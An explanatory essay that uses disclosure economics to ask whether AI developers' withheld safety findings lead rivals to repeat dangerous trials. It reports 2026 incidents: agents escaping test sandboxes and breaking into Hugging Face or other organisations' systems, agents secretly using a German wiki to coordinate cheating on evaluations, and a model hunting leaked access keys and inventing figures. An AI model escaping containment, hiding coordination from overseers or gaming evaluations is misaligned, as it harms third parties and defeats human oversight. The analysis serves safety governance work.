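# Do AI developers' withheld safety findings lead rivals to repeat dangerous trials?

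## What developers may withhold, and what it means to repeat a risky trial

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They learn much of what they know about the dangers by running the models and observing the results, and they publish part of what they learn. Because several of these companies build similar systems at about the same time, one can encounter a hazard that another has already encountered.

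Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills on a network that is sealed except for a server that fetches software packages, and the model gets out through that server. The company closes the hole and tells nobody outside. Three months later, a rival builds a test network with the same kind of server, and its model gets out too. The first company's silence may be to blame. It is also possible that the rival already knew about such holes, or was in too much of a hurry to check for them, and in either case a warning would have changed nothing. Whether undisclosed findings lead rivals to repeat dangerous trials depends on how often each of these explanations is true.

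### Trials and findings

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A risky trial is a test, training run or deployment that could cause serious harm and whose outcome nobody can learn without carrying it out. A safety finding is anything a developer learns that bears on how dangerous such a trial is. These findings can take four forms.

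An incident is an event that did harm, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A near miss could have caused serious harm but did not. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe an OpenAI model that searched public code repositories for access keys that other people had leaked there. When it failed to get the company earnings it was looking for, it made up the figures. A failed safety technique is a precaution that does not work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company rebuilt a server that its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had been misusing, but within days the agents were using it to reach the internet again. A bad evaluation result shows that a model is more dangerous, or harder to supervise, than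 its developer had hoped. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's tests of its Astra model showed a substantial decline in how much the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, can reveal about misbehaviour. OpenAI made that result public itself.

A withheld finding is one that a developer knows of but does not share with its rivals, even if it tells a regulator. An undetected incident is one the developer has not noticed, so it does not count as withheld.

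### Why developers learn by acting

Frontier developers cannot determine a model's abilities from a specification, because those abilities come from training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company tests models before release because it does not yet know what they can do. The most informative tests are also risky. Both Anthropic and OpenAI ran their hacking evaluations with reduced safeguards, since the usual filters would have hidden what the underlying model could do. Only the isolation of the test environment was then left to prevent the model from reaching other people's computers.

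Some failures do not show up in tests. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues for OpenAI that some problems arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real users, though even a small deployment can reveal them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026), quotes the company's account of a model built to work alone for very long periods, which, during limited internal use, behaved in ways that the existing deployment evaluations had not captured.

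When an error can be undone, repeating it wastes time and money, which is how economists measure the loss when they model rival firms hiding dead ends from one another. When a trial could cause irreversible harm, each repetition adds another chance of that harm. If five developers each run a trial with a 2% chance of disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. A disaster on that scale would be hard to hide, but news of it would come too late to be of much use. Rivals need to hear about the near misses and small failures that come before, while errors still do little harm. The post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* warns that the time in which such lapses are mostly embarrassing, and not catastrophic, is running out.

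### What counts as a repeat

No two trials are identical, since each developer tests its own model on its own machines. A developer repeats a risky trial when it runs one that carries a hazard and another developer already has a finding relevant to that hazard. This definition leaves open how broadly to describe the hazard, which strongly affects which trials count as repeats.

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic stressed that OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude had used a connection left open by a misconfiguration. The two accidents are different if classified by technical fault, but the same if classified as hacking tests in an environment that the developer wrongly believed was sealed. The broader description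 makes repetition look common, but a warning that general would be of little use because developers already know that test environments can leak. A useful finding has to be specific enough to act on and general enough to apply to another developer's system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for standard ways to describe and classify incidents and near misses. Until developers adopt such standards, any count of repeats will depend partly on who describes the incidents.

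### Three situations that look alike from outside

When a second developer has the same accident as the first, outsiders cannot tell from the accident alone what the first developer knew.

OpenAI may have known about an earlier incident and kept quiet. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of its agents took over a largely dormant German programming wiki and used it for roughly two months as a message board, trading tips on how to cheat in their evaluations. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter revealed the episode on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, and wrote that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier. OpenAI then confirmed the episode but, according to Nolan, did not say when it had found out. The date matters because the agents in the July break-in had coordinated in much the same way. TNW, a technology news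 site, points out that most of the dispute would be settled by a timeline showing when OpenAI learned of the wiki, what it did and why it chose not to publish.

The first developer may also say nothing because it hasn't noticed what happened. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins dated from April 2026, but neither the company nor its evaluation partner knew of any of them until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. A duty to disclose would not have helped during those three months, because Anthropic had no findings about the break-ins to withhold. Closer monitoring of the test logs might have helped, as Anthropic concedes.

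A large company can have evidence of a risk without its leaders understanding it. An OpenAI team saw agents using a hidden message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security alarm in early July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. It seems fair to say a developer has a finding once someone who can act on it understands what it means. By that standard, OpenAI arguably had only observations in June, which may reflect worse on the company than withholding a finding would.

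Disclosure dates can mislead for the same reason. OpenAI published six incidents on 16 September 2026, and Fried and Sabin report that the earliest dated from the previous October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the last six months. If both accounts are right, OpenAI could not have been concealing the earliest incident for the full eleven months, because it had not yet observed it for part of that time.

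A developer may also repeat a rival's mistake even when the knowledge needed to avoid it is freely available. Developers try to keep a model's chain of thought hidden from the system that assigns rewards during training, because a model that loses reward for stating a bad intention may learn to stop stating it. Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to that system in about 8% of the training episodes of its Claude Mythos Preview model. This was at least the company's second independent error of this kind, and the post that criticised Anthropic for it praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI later disclosed the same mistake in several of its own models. As Redwood Research, a safety research group, recounts in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found out only when it built an automatic detector and ran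 it over past training runs. OpenAI may have made some of these errors before Anthropic reported its own, so this is not a clean case of a rival ignoring a published warning. But OpenAI staff already knew that the practice was unwise and were working to prevent it. Secrecy between companies also can't explain why Anthropic repeated its own error.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its containment. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, pointed out that the lack of similar reports from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had nothing to report. Those developers may have had no escapes, failed to detect them, or chosen not to disclose them.

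### Four conditions for blaming secrecy

For one developer's secrecy to have caused a rival's repeat, all of the following must be true:

1. The first developer has the finding.
2. It withholds the finding, at least until the rival has run its trial.
3. The rival does not already know, whether from its own tests, from published research or by some other route.
4. The rival would have acted differently if told.

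Secrecy explains a repeat only when all four conditions hold, so it can be widespread and still explain few repeats. If each condition held in 70% of the cases that met the earlier ones, secrecy would account for about 24% of repeats (0.7⁴). The 70% figure is only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real rates. Anthropic's undetected break-ins did not meet the first condition, and the training errors at OpenAI did not meet the third.

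The fourth is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any observable response or corrective action, which suggests that warnings often go unused. But that evidence covers AI incidents in general, and a frontier developer has more reason than most to study an accident in a rival's test environment. Anthropic, for example, began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

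Even where all four conditions hold, secrecy may not be the only cause. Fried and Sabin note that many security experts believe basic controls could have prevented many of the 2026 incidents. If a rival lacked both the controls and the warning, either one might have prevented its incident.

### Disclosure to whom

A developer can disclose a finding to the public, to a regulator or to its rivals. Only public disclosure necessarily reaches all three. After the wiki story broke, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. If the report arrived before September, OpenAI had told a regulator while the public and, as far as outsiders can tell, its rivals had not been told.

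*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) finds no broad legal requirement in the United States to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. California requires the largest developers to notify a state office of certain critical incidents, but KQED points out that telling the state is not the same as telling the public. The notice also doesn't reach rivals unless the state passes it on.

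The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It defines incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice from a company to an authority after an event that meets a set threshold. Information sharing is continuous, usually runs in both directions and depends on trust. Many near misses fall below reporting thresholds, and the Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits them better. Its six member companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have piloted such an exchange under an agreement signed in March 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says that very few details of how it works are public. This complicates the second condition, since a finding missing from the public record may have reached rivals privately.

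Companies also promise different things to different audiences. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores sharing with other companies separately from sharing with government, and gives credit for sharing with other companies only when the information goes beyond what is already public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that would "aim to" inform government authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The developer said only that it "may also consider" disclosure to other outside organisations, which presumably include rivals.

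### Three positions

Some argue that secrecy causes repetition, because a developer that hides a failure leaves the next one to discover it in the same dangerous way. Felstead, for example, lists preventing repeated mistakes among the benefits of sharing incidents and near misses. Others mainly blame competitive haste, weak controls and errors in execution, which a rival's warning would not fix. A third group argues that more disclosure can add risk, since details that help one developer avoid a hazard may help someone else exploit it.

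## The case that secrecy makes rivals repeat dangerous trials

Economists developed this argument for drug research, where failure is routine and expensive. To find one drug, a company typically screens 5,000 to 10,000 compounds. About 250 go on to animal testing, about five reach human trials, and the company records the rest in a private database. Competitors working on the same disease tend to try similar compounds and abandon them for the same reasons.

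Akcigit and Liu (2011), in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, asked why companies keep dead-end findings to themselves and what harm this does. A dead-end finding is a company's private discovery that a line of research does not work. A revised draft, *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, followed in 2013, and the journal version in 2016.

When the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited colleagues to work on a difficult problem openly on a blog, 27 of them solved it in 37 days. Akcigit and Liu attribute the speed to nobody having to repeat anyone else's failed idea. Andrew Wiles, by contrast, worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years. When referees found a mistake in his first proof, he refused to release the proof because he feared someone else would repair it and take the prize.

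### Two firms, two lines of research

In the model, two competing firms each work on either a risky or a safe line of research at any one time. The risky line might be a new kind of cancer drug, and the safe line a small improvement to an existing one. Results arrive at random on both lines. A result on the safe line always brings a modest prize, while a result on the risky line brings either a much larger prize or the discovery that the line is a dead end. The risky line is the better bet on average, so both firms start there. The first firm to reach a prize takes all of it, and one firm makes discoveries faster than the other.

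A firm's success becomes public, for instance because the firm has to patent it, but its dead ends and its choice of what to work on next stay private. A firm that hears nothing from its rival therefore can't tell whether the rival is still searching or has moved on.

Suppose the slower firm finds the dead end first and switches to the safe line. If it announces what it found, the faster firm switches too, and they race for the safe prize. If it keeps quiet, the faster firm keeps searching where there is nothing to find. The slower firm then has the safe line to itself until its rival also reaches the dead end.

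The gain from silence is easy to calculate. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the monthly rates at which the slower and the faster firm make discoveries, r the monthly rate at which they discount future earnings, and s the safe prize minus the cost of the research. Racing for the safe prize from the start is worth sλ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂ + r) to the slower firm. Silence adds a further

sλ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂ + r)²

In Akcigit and Liu's drug example, the safe line of research is worth about $6.6 million to the slower firm if it discloses its finding and about $11.1 million if it does not. These values assume a discovery rate of 0.026 for the slower firm and 0.065 for the faster one, a discount rate of 0.004, and a $24 million payoff from the safe line.

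The extra term is positive whenever the safe line has any value. Nothing offsets it, because in the model a rival's failure does not harm the firm that stays silent. Both firms therefore hide every dead end they find.

### Two kinds of loss

If the firms pooled their information, both would work on the risky line until one got a result and announced it. Both would then move to the safe line. Akcigit and Liu prove that no other plan gives a higher joint profit. Competing firms depart from this plan in two ways.

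Secrecy wastes money when one firm keeps paying for research on a line that the other already knows will not work. It may also lead a firm to abandon a line that would have worked. As months pass without an announcement, the slower firm grows more pessimistic, since a faster rival would probably have succeeded by now if the line were any good. In the drug example, the slower firm first believes that the risky line has a 17% chance of being good. After 36 months of silence, its estimate has fallen to about 6% and it switches to the safe line, even though the rival may simply not have found anything yet.

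Akcigit and Liu simulated many such contests, with figures taken loosely from reports by the drug industry.

| | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share everything |
|---|---|---|
| Research time per successful risky drug | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Research cost per successful risky drug | $499 million | $382 million |
| Average time the slower firm wastes on a known dead end | 9.6 months | none |
| Average time the faster firm wastes on a known dead end | 11.4 months | none |

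The loss hardly depends on how much the firms stand to gain by hiding. When the safe line offers a net return of just $1, secrecy still destroys $19.3 million, or 12% of what the firms could earn together. When the return is $30 million, the loss is 13%. Nearly all of the loss comes from duplication, though Akcigit and Liu warn that early abandonment would matter much more if the calculation included patients who have to wait longer for a drug. The 12% is only illustrative, but it reflects the general point that a tiny private gain is enough to make a firm withhold information that would save its rival a great deal.

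### Paying firms to report failures

A firm could in principle sell its dead-end findings, but buyers can't judge what the information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. Akcigit and Liu therefore analyse a scheme with a mediator, in which both firms deposit money in advance. A firm that finds a dead end proves it to the mediator and collects a fixed payment from its rival's deposit, and both firms then move to the safe line.

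The payments have to be large enough that a firm does better by reporting at once than by waiting or by leaving the scheme to exploit what it knows. They must also make each firm better off inside the scheme than outside it before anyone has found anything. The payments can be small. When the safe line's net return is $1, paying the slower firm 50 cents or the faster one 20 cents recovers the whole $19.3 million. When the return is $10 million, payments of $4.7 million and $1.8 million respectively recover $22 million. The slower firm needs more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line.

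Akcigit and Liu do not present the scheme as practical, because the right payments depend on details of the model that no real mediator would know. The scheme also requires firms to be able to prove that a line of research has failed.

### Whether secrecy makes rivals bolder

Later theory supports part of this argument and challenges part of it. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) study two players who take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one that may never pay. Each sees the other's choices but not their results. If the risky option is worthless, the players try it at least as often as they would if results were public. When neither randomises its choices, they can try it up to twice as often as would be best for them jointly, because a player who keeps choosing the risky option appears to have had success with it, which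 encourages the other to continue.

Something similar could happen in AI if a developer takes a rival's continued use of a training method as a sign that the method is safe. But the model doesn't include a race for a single prize. Its players experiment too little when results are public, because each waits to learn from the other. Secrecy partly corrects this, but that benefit shrinks or disappears when every attempt can harm outsiders.

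*Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) offers a counterargument. In its model, two players each receive private evidence about a risky project and compete to invest first. A player who can still be first has to consider that its rival may have held back because of bad news. Players therefore gather more evidence and invest later than they would if evidence were public. A working-paper version, *Negative results in science* (2025), uses this result to argue against mandatory disclosure of negative results when competition is severe. It recommends that governments reduce winner-takes-all competition first.

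Which model fits AI better depends on what rivals can see. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, a firm becomes cautious when it notices that its rival has not moved. A delayed product launch might give such a signal. But a developer whose model escapes from a test environment is likely to repair the environment and carry on testing, so its rivals see no hesitation that could make them careful. Akcigit and Liu's model therefore seems to fit better for hazards inside a company's own testing and training.

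### From wasted research to accidents

In AI, the risky line is a particular way of testing, training or deploying a model, the dead end is the discovery that it is dangerous, and the safe line is a slower or more expensive method. A developer that has learned of the danger can repair its systems or change its method, while a rival that hasn't been told goes on as before. The gain from silence differs somewhat from the one in the drug model because AI developers can often fix a hazard. A warning would therefore save the rival the time needed to have the accident, investigate it and find a repair, rather than push it out of that line of work. By saying nothing, the first developer keeps that time as a lead.

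AI also differs from drug research in who is harmed. Akcigit and Liu count only the two firms' profits. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the damage fell on another company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to prevent them. Withholding safety findings can therefore do far more damage in AI than in drug research, and most of that damage doesn't appear in either developer's accounts.

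A rival's accident can also hurt the developer that kept quiet, which gives it a reason to speak that drug companies in the model lack. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. The paper compares this risk to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that turned much of the American public against nuclear power. Customers and legislators may not distinguish between the company that had the accident and its competitors. In the most extreme case, a catastrophe would eliminate the market entirely.

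### When a developer would disclose

These changes lead to a simple condition. Let q be the number of accidents at rival companies that disclosure would prevent on average, and L the loss that the disclosing developer would itself suffer from each one. Let G be the value of the lead it would give up, and C the reputational and legal cost of admitting what happened. A developer that follows its own interest discloses only if

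qL > G + C

The drug model is the special case in which L and C are both zero, so even a tiny lead is enough to keep a firm quiet. This is why a $1 prize can do so much damage. But if a rival's accident would harm the silent developer, a developer with only a trivial lead at stake might well disclose what it found. For AI, unlike for drugs, the argument from secrecy therefore requires the lead and the harm from admitting the finding to be large compared with the harm the developer expects from its rivals' accidents.

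Even so, private and public interests can differ widely. Suppose disclosure would prevent 0.1 accidents on average, each doing $1 billion of harm, and the first developer would bear 5% of that harm through stricter rules and lost customers. Disclosure would then save society as a whole $100 million, of which the developer's share would be $5 million. If disclosure would also cost the developer $20 million through a reduced lead, bad publicity and lawsuits, it will keep quiet. Disclosure would benefit the developer financially only if it bore more than 20% of the harm.

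The condition also suggests that developers are most likely to withhold near misses. A near miss is useful to rivals mainly as a warning of something worse, and a developer can easily persuade itself that the worse outcome is unlikely. It then treats q as small, while the embarrassment of admitting the near miss is certain and immediate. If a developer instead believes that a rival is about to cause a disaster that would destroy the industry, L is close to the value of the developer's whole business, and silence looks foolish even on selfish grounds.

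How much developers value a lead is hard to observe directly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three, but each counts only its own share of the loss. With illustrative figures, the racing companies take 18 months, whereas they would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint interest. Impatience and disregard for rivals' losses explain less than a tenth of each company's reluctance to accept another month of delay. The rest must come from the contest for commercial leadership.

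If developers want a lead that much, then G is large and many of them will withhold findings even though a rival's catastrophe would ruin them too. But Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies race at a speed chosen in advance. The result therefore shows how much a lead must matter to developers if they are racing that hard, but it isn't evidence that they are.

Secrecy about capabilities may also keep companies racing. In Gan's model, companies that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the jointly best pace, because none of them could get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two firms have more difficulty keeping to a slower, safer pace when each can hide its internal capabilities until it deploys them. Both results concern capabilities, and a company could share every accident report while hiding its progress.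 Still, they add to the case against secrecy, because companies that hide their progress may drive each other to run dangerous trials sooner than they otherwise would.

Akcigit and Liu's remedy would work on the same condition, with a payment to cover the gap between the two sides. In the example with $1 billion of harm, the developer would need at least $15 million to disclose what it knows. An insurer might serve as the mediator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that compulsory insurance, particularly if developers insured one another, could make the insurer a central regulator of the industry's safety practices. However, paying developers to report accidents would give them slightly less reason to avoid accidents, a problem that matters less for drugs.

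### How many accidents a warning could prevent

The benefit of disclosure depends on more than the developer's willingness to speak. Imagine that n developers try the same kind of trial one after another. With probability p the hazard is real, and then every developer that runs the trial has an accident. The accidents stay private unless someone reports them. The first developer works out the cause of its accident with probability d, and a rival that receives a warning stops with probability h. If the first developer discloses whatever it finds, it prevents

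p × d × (n − 1) × h

accidents on average.

If four developers face a hazard that is real with probability 0.2 and none of them discloses anything, they have 0.8 accidents on average, of which 0.6 are repeats. Disclosure prevents all 0.6 repeats if the first developer always finds the cause (d = 1) and its rivals always heed the warning (h = 1). If d and h are both 0.5, disclosure prevents only 0.15 repeats, a quarter of the total. Detection and attention to warnings matter equally here, since raising either one from 0.5 to 1 doubles the number of repeats prevented to 0.3.

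The lower number is a little too pessimistic because it assumes that only the first developer can warn the others. If each developer that has an accident finds the cause half the time and reports it, later developers are more likely to be warned before their turn. The average number of accidents prevented then rises from 0.15 to about 0.21.

Warnings can also prevent fewer accidents if they come late, because a warning is no use to a company that has already run the trial. If two of the three rivals have run it by the time the first developer understands its accident, a warning prevents 0.2 accidents instead of 0.6, even with perfect detection and perfect attention.

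These averages measure the benefit of a disclosure policy before anyone knows whether the hazard exists. Once a developer has a finding, it knows that the hazard is real and what causes it, so p and d no longer reduce the benefit. If three rivals have yet to run the trial and h is 0.5, disclosure prevents 1.5 accidents on average, ten times the 0.15 that the same assumptions gave in advance. Disclosure can therefore have a small benefit on average but a large one in the few cases where a developer has something to disclose.

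For a rival that already knows about the hazard and proceeds anyway, h is zero. If most developers are like that, even honest disclosure will prevent few accidents.

### The argument as people make it about AI

The fullest version of this argument as applied to AI is a 2025 post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, which uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research private for commercial reasons. A developer might do this to be known as the only safe one, to have a head start when regulation tightens, or to keep others from hearing of a precaution it considers too expensive to adopt. The post predicts that rivals will release models that the hidden research could have made safer, and that each company will need its own team to rediscover the same things. It adds that outside researchers may neglect an obvious question because they wrongly assume that someone inside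 a company is working on it, a counterpart to the early abandonment in Akcigit and Liu's model.

The author relies mainly on statements by current and former employees, who do not all agree. One OpenAI researcher said that the company publishes most of its work relevant to extreme risks, while a former colleague recalled pushback against publishing such work. The post also cites interviews at self-driving car companies, where staff described safety data as a competitive advantage. The author is confident that AI developers keep some safety research private but is much less sure why, and thinks most of it probably stays private because of a lack of time and because many results are only modestly interesting.

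Most of that evidence is about research, not accidents. A hidden technique leads to a repeated accident only if a rival runs a trial that the technique would have made safe. The post gives no example of this.

One reader of the post objected that customers have little reason to pay extra for a supplier that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because that risk falls on everybody, not just the supplier's customers. If so, a developer gains little by being the only one to know how to prevent such a catastrophe, and G is small for the findings that matter most. The author replied that everyday failures and signs of catastrophic risk often overlap. A model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks, for example, would worry a business customer as well as a safety researcher. The reply seems right for many of the hazards developers have met so far, so even findings about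 extreme risks can have commercial value.

Felstead comes to the question from competition law. Each developer would be better off if all of them were careful, but each fears losing ground by being careful alone. Felstead thinks several kinds of cooperation could change this, including sharing information about incidents and near misses, partly by giving each company a stake in the others' safety. Felstead takes a more demanding proposal from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company would pause work on it and the others would be told. They would then pause work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place.

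If developers kept to such an agreement, h would be close to 1, whereas an ordinary warning leaves each rival free to carry on. Companies may hesitate to sign an agreement for fear of antitrust law. Felstead's paper is weak evidence that secrecy causes accidents, because it offers no data on how often developers repeat one another's mistakes.

After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, people at other companies began to make this argument. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at its rival Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the model in charge had been aware of the hacking, or whether its goals and those of the models working under it had diverged. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more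 detail so that others could learn from the episode. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

Schulman's questions suggest that at least one competitor did not know how the attack had come about and thought the answer worth having. It is harder to say whether Thinking Machines would have run any of its own trials differently. Michele Catasta, who heads AI at the software company Replit, told Forlini that the whole industry should prepare for more incidents of this kind. If he is right, the details would have been valuable to many companies.

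Not everyone who wants more disclosure wants it to be compulsory. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter argues that policy should aim above all for rapid disclosure, shared information and joint repair, but warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave both government and industry knowing less. A law that punishes developers for what they report raises C, what a developer loses by admitting a problem, so a developer that was close to reporting may decide not to.

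## The case that secrecy is not the main cause

One developer's silence leads to another's accident only if the rival doesn't learn of the danger another way and would have heeded a warning. There are good reasons to doubt both conditions. Rivals can sometimes infer bad news from silence, developers may profit from sharing what they know about safety, and staff, evaluators and journalists also pass on information. Some companies repeat accidents because they overlooked their own earlier ones or continued despite a published warning.

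### Inferring bad news from silence

Under certain conditions, a firm cannot hide a bad result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, buyers know that the seller has counted them, and the seller may keep quiet but may not lie. Buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have promised "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Sellers foresee this and state the true number.

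Economists call this unravelling, because one seller after another loses by staying silent. The seller with a full box labels it to stand out. The seller with 99 apples then has the best unlabelled box, so he gains by labelling it too, and so on down to the empty box. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Buyers assume that whatever he omits is bad, so he discloses everything that matters to them.

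A developer with a reassuring safety result likewise has good reason to publish it, since customers and investors will think better of the company. If customers and investors treat a missing result as a bad one, rivals can too. But the pressure to disclose comes only from customers and investors, because a developer loses nothing when a competitor suspects a bad result and slows down.

### When silence may mean that nobody looked

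Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyers in his model can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but real buyers rarely can.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer, which Dye (2015) restates in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, is that investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, because a manager with no news cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent without revealing that they have any. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) likewise finds that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.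 A developer may thus withhold a bad result even when it has no lead over its rivals to protect.

How well a developer can hide in this way depends on how likely it is to have tested. Suppose a hazard is real with probability 0.2, a developer has tested for it with probability t, and it publishes only good results. It stays silent whenever the hazard is real, which has probability 0.2. It also stays silent when there is no hazard but it has not tested, which has probability 0.8(1 − t). A rival that hears nothing should therefore put the chance of the hazard at

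0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8(1 − t)) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.8t)

| Chance that the developer has tested (t) | Rival's estimate of the hazard after silence | Chance that the silent developer is hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When t is 0.5, five out of six silent developers are withholding nothing, and the rival's estimate of the chance of a hazard rises only from 0.2 to 0.33. A rival that cancels its trial only if it thinks the hazard is more likely than not will go ahead unless t is above 0.75. Silence is therefore a useful warning only if outsiders are fairly sure that the developer has looked for the hazard.

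Even then, the rival has to have the particular hazard in mind. Grossman's buyers know that the box is meant to hold apples, but a company that has never thought of a package server as an escape route can infer nothing from a competitor's silence about package servers. Many of the hazards that developers discover by running their models are surprises like this. At best, a rival can learn only to be careful from silence, not what caused a bad result or how to fix it.

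People may also fail to infer bad news from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and could choose to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback about what had been withheld. The informed players predicted these reactions accurately on average, and those who expected to get away with withholding information tended to withhold more. Rival developers are more expert than the subjects of an experiment, but they seldom find out what a competitor has withheld, so they get little of the feedback that would teach them to distrust silence.

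A long report can also conceal bad results. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that everything else is no better than the worst fact reported, but can't tell how much worse it is. If a developer publishes dozens of evaluation results, its rivals may likewise be unable to tell how bad the unpublished ones are.

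One company's disclosure sometimes makes it harder for others to stay quiet. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how, after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries, other banks made similar announcements. The same happened among waste-management firms after Chambers Development took a write-off. A likely explanation is that one announcement makes investors think it more likely that other firms have examined the same problem. Anthropic's search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 fits this pattern, though its motive may have been concern about safety rather than pressure from investors.

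### Laws that require testing

If the law requires every developer to run a particular test, and outsiders know when each has run it, t is 1. Silence about the result then implies that it was bad, even if no law requires publication. A testing requirement can therefore reveal some of what a disclosure requirement would.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to find out how harmful their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones, which encourages testing. If disclosure is compulsory, a firm must publish bad results and lose sales, so fewer firms test. Consumers then learn more from each test, but there are fewer tests, and Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society. If the government could control testing perfectly, compulsory disclosure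 would clearly be better, because firms could no longer avoid bad results by not testing.

In the AI example, suppose half of developers test when disclosure is voluntary, and a disclosure law halves that share. The chance that a developer finds the hazard falls from 10% to 5%. Rivals receive an explicit warning in that 5% of cases, whereas under voluntary disclosure they would have received none. But if developers obey the law, they stay silent only when they have not tested, so a rival that hears nothing returns to its original estimate of a 0.2 chance of the hazard. Under voluntary disclosure, silence would have raised that estimate to 0.33. Whether the law makes the rival safer overall depends on what precautions it would have taken at the higher estimate.

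Polinsky and Shavell assume that each firm makes a different product, so one firm's finding does not affect the others. Their model therefore leaves out how disclosure can help rivals avoid the same accident, so it probably understates the case for compulsory disclosure in AI. It also leaves out another reason firms might not test. A developer that expects its rivals to publish their results may wait for them to pay for the tests.

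Real testing laws are also narrower than the ideal one. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test how a mattress withstood a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic. If a law required AI developers to test for hacking ability, others could learn something from a developer's silence about hacking, but nothing about hazards that legislators had not thought of.

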